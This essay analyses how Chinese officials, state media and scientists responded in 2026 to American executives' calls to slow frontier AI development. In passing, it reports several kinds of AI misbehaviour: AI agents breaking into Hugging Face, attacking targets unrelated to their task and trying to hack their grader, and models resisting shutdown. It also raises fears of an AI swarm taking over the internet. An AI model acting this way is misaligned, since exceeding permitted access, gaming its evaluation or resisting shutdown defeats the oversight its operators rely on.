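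Other evidence suggests that the government adopted safety language because it suited its diplomacy. Its diplomats were the first to use some of the strongest language. The official notice of the latest framework, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the series of frameworks as a way of carrying out the foreign ministry's 2023 Initiative. At the conference where Xi warned of loss of control, 29 countries signed up to a new World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and China has to talk about safety if it wants to lead such a body. Diplomacy also explains CnAISDA's English-only website better than the idea that scientists persuaded the government.

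Events explain some of the change without either account. TC260 began writing about recursive self-improvement after AI was already doing a good deal of the research at AI companies, and it cited industry reports of models that resisted shutdown. It could have written those passages from the news, without any contact with IDAIS signatories. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That gives China reason to worry about advanced AI and also to want equally good models of its own.

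The two readings differ most clearly in what they predict about restrictions on developers. If the government were only borrowing the scientists' words, it would adopt their descriptions of danger and leave out their demands for restrictions. So far it has mostly done this. None of the binding rules described here makes a developer stop because a model is too capable, spend a fixed share of its budget on safety, or get approval for a large training run. But a government that had recently become worried might also act this way for a year or two, since the pledges and recommendations of 2019 and 2020 also came before binding rules on algorithms. Compulsory tests for loss of control before a model's release would be evidence that the scientists had persuaded the government, especially if the tests delayed a leading Chinese model.

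The scientists have probably helped to convince some officials that people could lose control of AI. There is much less evidence that they have convinced the leadership to accept slower progress in order to prevent it. The guest on ChinaTalk thought in May that the government had opened the subject for discussion but had not reached a position. In September, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026), described Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers who believe that will build warning systems and write standards, but won't see much need to stop.

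## How China answered the American calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of three leading American AI companies publicly called for slower AI development. Chinese scientists and officials had been warning for three years that people might lose control of AI, and now they had a concrete proposal to respond to. Their response is the closest thing so far to a test of what those warnings predict, but the test is flawed, mostly because of what the Americans proposed and who proposed it.

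### The proposals of July and September

The first call came from employees of the AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up their phrase on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared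 that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

His plan has three steps, which he thought could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
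3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, so Anthropic had not yet promised a slowdown. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training. He hoped pacing would give researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels.

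According to AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation, but that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. He asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He recommended coordinated pacing because it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

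These terms are worse for China than a simple mutual slowdown, which would leave it as far behind in capability as before. Adding tighter chip controls would slow Chinese developers more than American ones, so they would fall further behind. Even a Chinese official who believed Amodei was sincere would have had good reason to dislike the plan.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. The day before the essay appeared, Altman had told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

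Trump rejected the executives' proposal within two days. He said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and wrote the next day that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China. The proposal therefore never became an American offer to Xi, which only Trump could have made.

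### What Anthropic and OpenAI slowed

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No particular incident had prompted the decision.

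Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company used the time to clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. On the same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed internal development too, "at a real competitive cost". Reports of his essay don't include how long the slowdown lasted or which work it affected.

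Anthropic's delay is a full slowdown because it is deliberate and holds up a more capable model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China is three to nine months behind, a six-week delay at every American laboratory would use up about a sixth to nearly half of the lead. But only Anthropic is known to have delayed by that much, and the effect on its lead won't show until its next model comes out later than planned.

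Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes that passage alongside a proposal to block the training or release of models that become too capable before their safety improves. Amodei also wanted a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

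Amodei's November essay still linked safety cooperation to containing China. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also endorsed three bills as ways to restrain China. The White House had meanwhile backed steps like embedded evaluators, the part of the plan that does not slow anyone down.

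### The foreign ministry's reply

The most quoted Chinese answer came on 14 September, two days after the September essay, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a regular press briefing that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance and served no one's interest. Guo wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

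Many Western reports, such as *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), treated this as a refusal to slow down. ChinaTechNews went further and wrote that Trump and Xi had both rejected the idea, although its evidence for Xi's position was Guo's remark.

Neither the English nor the Chinese version of Guo's remarks mentions slowing down. The Chinese for "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (朱 and 王, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster, describes the question as being about American companies that call Chinese AI a threat to the United States. Xinhua's English account gives the background as both the calls to slow down and Amodei's argument about a Chinese advantage. Guo may therefore have been complaining that Amodei called *China* dangerous, rather than AI.

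That reading makes sense, because the government was publishing warnings of its own. On the same day, the standards committee TC260 released a framework that warns about AI systems improving themselves, so it would have been odd for the foreign ministry to dismiss such warnings as scaremongering.

Still, Guo didn't agree to a slowdown. The ministry knew about the executives' calls and could easily have said that China would discuss a joint slowdown if Washington proposed one, but Guo talked about open development instead. The answer is best read as rejecting the way Amodei talked about China and avoiding the question of pace.

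Reports also differ somewhat on which ministry replied. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes to the commerce ministry the harsher remark that the essay was "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Faisal later wrote that the foreign ministry had dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy, which combines the two remarks.

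The "fear-mongering" remark came from the foreign ministry, since AP, Xinhua and the state broadcaster all attribute it to Guo. It is less certain that the commerce ministry made the other remark. Stan took it from the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the People's Daily, but two long articles in the same newspaper later that week quote Guo on the subject but not the commerce ministry. If the remark is genuine, it matters because the commerce ministry was already preparing China's own export controls on AI.

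### The security minister and the president

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about the dangers of AI on 13 September, one day after Amodei's. The timing attracted attention because Chen runs the country's intelligence service and secret police. However, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported no sign that he had coordinated the essay with the American calls. A minister's long essay in an official journal would also normally take more than a day to write and clear, so Chen's is better evidence of what the ministry already thought than of how it reacted.

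Chen listed six main risks. The first was that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as translated in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen meant that "hostile forces" could use AI to cheaply produce political rumours and stir up conflict. Chen also worried about foreign spies using AI to collect secrets, and about American models that are good at finding software flaws.

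An official with these worries wants content controls and better cyber defences. Slowing frontier AI development in China wouldn't help with either, and it might leave China with weaker tools against the American models that Chen named. Chen's essay warns strongly about AI without wanting less of it. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI a new arena for rivalry between major powers, and treats innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) likewise presents the system Chen wanted as a way to keep AI's development healthy and orderly.

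One passage nonetheless reads like a reply to Amodei. Chen warned that countries with an advantage in AI could cite national security to justify technology controls, monopolise industry standards and build closed systems. Xi had made a similar complaint in July, so Chen may not have been responding to Amodei's essay. But Chen's warning shows how a security official was likely to interpret a slowdown that came with chip controls.

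Xi isn't known to have answered the American executives himself. The summit in Washington on 24 September produced the official dialogue and the channel for AI incidents, but no agreement on pace. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Chinese officials have used that phrase for years. A government could honour it by slowing AI development, or by improving off switches without slowing down.

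### The case in the state media

The Global Times answered the executives much more directly than any official did. Between 14 and 18 September it published three reports quoting at least ten Chinese analysts, who agreed that the calls served American interests. Most of them study telecoms, trade or policy. None was quoted arguing that AI is safe. The newspaper acknowledged "legitimate safety concerns" that needed global discussion, but attacked the executives' motives.

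The main argument was that the American companies' behaviour didn't match their words. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge share sale. Anthropic had also signed deals for computing power worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology institute in Beijing, suggested that Anthropic could use safety as a respectable explanation if its growth slowed.

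Western sceptics apply the same test to Chinese pledges. It was a fair test in September, because Anthropic had asked everyone to slow down but was not known to have slowed anything itself. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, went on to predict that no company would slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running" (quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

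Ma's prediction looked wrong by the end of November, if Anthropic's account of its delay is true. The timing also fits badly with Zhang's theory. Anthropic raised $81 billion before its shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. A company that talked about safety only to sell shares would have less reason to report a costly delay after selling them. But Anthropic still has a share price to defend and customers who like to buy from a careful company.

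Another complaint was that strict testing and audits would hurt latecomers more than leaders. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that large companies can absorb the cost and smaller ones can't. His argument has some merit, since Zhipu and MiniMax have far less to spend than Anthropic, and an audit doesn't get cheaper for a smaller company. The Chinese government could solve this problem by paying for the audits.

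The analysts' claims about containment were their best supported. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics thought the demands revealed a desire to preserve the American advantage in AI, which Amodei had openly said he wanted to do. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while proposing to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has argued for cooperation on AI safety for years, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

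Dong Ting of Tsinghua had questioned American motives in much the same way a year earlier, and those doubts were a fairly good guide to the mood of September 2026. Someone who had read only the IDAIS statements would have expected a warmer reception for an American who warned about loss of control and asked for international coordination.

The Global Times tends to be harsher than Chinese diplomats, but one of its analysts, Zhou Mi of a trade research academy, called for coordination among the major economies, saying that no single country could handle AI's challenges alone. The paper's editors choose analysts who will say what they want to print, so its reports are a good guide to what the party was happy for people to read, but not a reliable one to what Chinese experts think.

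### The forum in Hong Kong

The November essays got a more thoughtful answer on 2 December at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. Tsinghua and two universities in Hong Kong and Singapore held the forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The South China Morning Post reported on its panels the next day. This account relies on two articles that relay that report, by Faisal and by Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

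Gao Wen gave the bluntest reply. Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, and briefed the Politburo at its first study session on AI in 2018. Gao said that "development is paramount" and that nobody should hold AI back because of "one concern or another". Gao wants regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) described the researchers' alternative to a slowdown as "targeted safeguards".

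Gao had just argued against slowing down, but accepted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. These restrictions resemble the red line on self-improvement that scientists set in Beijing in 2024. Read literally, they would cover nearly every frontier model, because developers of large language models don't specify in advance everything a model will be able to do. A narrow reading would cover only systems that change their own objectives while running, which companies have little commercial reason to build.

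The narrow reading also doesn't cover what worries Amodei, which is an AI system designing and training a more capable successor exactly as its developers asked. That system wouldn't have altered its own goals or done anything it wasn't designed for, so Gao's limits might not apply. The Beijing red line would apply unless people had approved and assisted.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than a few powerful people with vested interests. The complaint about vested interests is reasonable, but it applies to markets too. Amodei attributes the danger to commercial competition that pushes companies to cut corners, and market prices can't reflect a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

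Gong's other idea was to treat AI like civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. The Venice signatories of 2024 had also drawn on aviation. The comparison supports much tougher rules than China has now. A new aircraft needs official certification, which often takes years, before it can carry passengers, and regulators ground whole fleets after accidents. In 2019 China's regulator was the first major one to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Under similar rules, AI companies would release new models far more slowly, though they could keep training them. Gong also urged mandatory incident reporting, which would supply some of the evidence he wants, but only after incidents have happened.

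Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, Gao's approach has a serious problem, because regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them before they exist. They would have to test models throughout training and be ready to stop, or leave a wide margin by moving more slowly. Xue isn't reported to have concluded that development should slow down, and he had avoided the question of a pause in his July interview.

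Xue said then that AI must not improve itself without human engineers. The Hong Kong panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with systems that build their successors with little human involvement. Such systems may be close to needing no human involvement at all, and none of the panellists is reported to have proposed a way to stop before that point.

The panellists also saw room for China and the United States to cooperate on safety. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Gao argued that cooperation would speed up AI progress, while conflict would hurt both sides. This argument is friendly to the United States but nearly the opposite of what Amodei had asked for.

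The panel is not good evidence of an official reply. Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's secretary for justice but didn't mention the argument about slowing down. If Beijing had wanted to use Gao's words as a message to Washington, it would probably have had Xinhua, its main news agency, report them.

### Scientists and companies who didn't answer

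Gao and Gong signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, while Xue signed three. This is weak evidence because it covers only three people, but it fits the suspicion that the Chinese scientists best known in the West are more worried than other senior advisers. An American who followed only the IDAIS signatories would have missed Gao, who advises the state on AI strategy.

Reassuring statements deserve the same scepticism as alarming ones. If a Chinese scientist's warning proves only that the authorities tolerate it, the same is true of "development is paramount", which party leaders have said in one form or another since Deng Xiaoping. Gao took no risk by saying it. Xue departed further from the official mood, so his remark is better evidence of what he thinks.

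Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zeng Yi were not among the analysts in the Global Times reports or the panellists named in accounts of the forum. Zeng's answer would have been the most interesting, since he had said in February that it was better to slow down a bit. Perhaps nobody asked them. But Amodei had also made it awkward for them to agree, because a Chinese scientist who publicly supported the essay would have seemed to side with an American executive who wanted to cut off China's chips. The chip controls may therefore have kept the people in China who were most likely to support the rest of the plan from speaking publicly.

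No leading Chinese developer is known to have slowed its work in response either. The safety steps that Moonshot and DeepSeek took that autumn were unrelated to the pace of their work. Even Zhang Peng of Zhipu isn't known to have welcomed Amodei's proposal, although he had signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

This silence is hard to interpret. Anthropic kept its delay private until 30 November, so nobody in China could have matched it earlier, and a company would need more than a few days to decide to postpone a training run. Chinese developers also see themselves as behind, and a six-week delay hurts a company more when it is trying to catch up and struggling to get chips.

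### How much this refusal can show

The people with the most authority in China gave the least direct answers.

| Who | Position | Answer on slowing down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xi Jinping | Can bind every developer | None known |
| Guo Jiakun | Speaks for the foreign ministry | Didn't mention it |
| Chen Yixin | Runs the security ministry | None, since the essay wasn't a reply |
| Gao Wen | Advises on national AI strategy | No |
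| Gong Ke | Heads a research institute | Not because executives want it |
| Xue Lan | Advises the State Council | None reported |
| Analysts in the Global Times | No authority | No |

China showed no interest in a slowdown, but it didn't reject one, because its government had no offer to accept or reject. The US president opposed the idea, and Amodei couldn't promise anything on the president's behalf. A Chinese analyst who took Amodei's essay as a sign of what the US government would do would have made the same mistake as an American who takes a Tsinghua professor's signature for Chinese government policy.

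The slowdown was partial and short, and Chinese inspectors had no way to confirm it. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm that pretraining starts in January. But Amodei's example of such an evaluator is METR, an American organisation that Beijing has no particular reason to trust.

For these reasons the episode is weak evidence about whether China would accept a mutual slowdown that both sides could verify. For example, a reader might have put the chance at 20 percent beforehand. If a Chinese government that would accept such a deal had an 80 percent chance of showing no interest in Amodei's version, and one that would never accept such a deal had a 95 percent chance, then China's lack of interest lowers the estimate only to about 17 percent.

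The episode is better evidence of how China would respond to a unilateral American slowdown. China would only have to carry on as before, and its companies appear to be doing that. If the warnings of the previous three years had reflected a strong wish to go slower, someone in authority could have used the American calls as an excuse to express it, but nobody is known to have done so.

China's reaction should reassure Americans in one respect. A government that cared only about catching up would have done well to praise Amodei, make an easy promise to follow, and let the Americans slow down first. Instead the foreign ministry complained and the state media tried hard to discredit the proposal, which made an American slowdown less likely. This counts against the theory that Chinese talk about safety is a trick to hold back American laboratories. Beijing may have passed up this chance to deceive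 because it never thought a slowdown would happen, or because it feared the chip controls more than it wanted the extra time.

One objection is that these excuses for China will apply next time too. Any American president who proposed a slowdown would have to convince Congress that China wouldn't win the race, and would probably keep the export controls for that reason. The first step would probably be small and hard to verify. If China turns down every such offer, it doesn't matter in practice that it might have accepted a perfect one.

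This objection is strong, but the Cold War suggests it goes too far. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout that period, and Moscow still signed the treaties of 1963 and 1972. But presidents made those offers, and the export controls had less effect on what the treaties limited, since the Soviets could build warheads without Western parts. Access to chips determines who can train frontier models, so Chinese officials will find it much harder to treat chip controls and a slowdown as separate subjects.

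Whether a better American offer could work therefore depends on why Chinese speakers disliked this one. The analysts in the Global Times objected mainly to containment. An offer made by the president, with some concession on chips, might meet that objection. Gao and Gong are not reported to have mentioned chips. They thought that development comes first and that a few worried executives shouldn't set its pace, and they would presumably think so even if every export control disappeared. If Xi agrees with Gao, better terms won't be enough, and Beijing would have to become much more afraid of AI than it now seems to be before it agreed to slow down.
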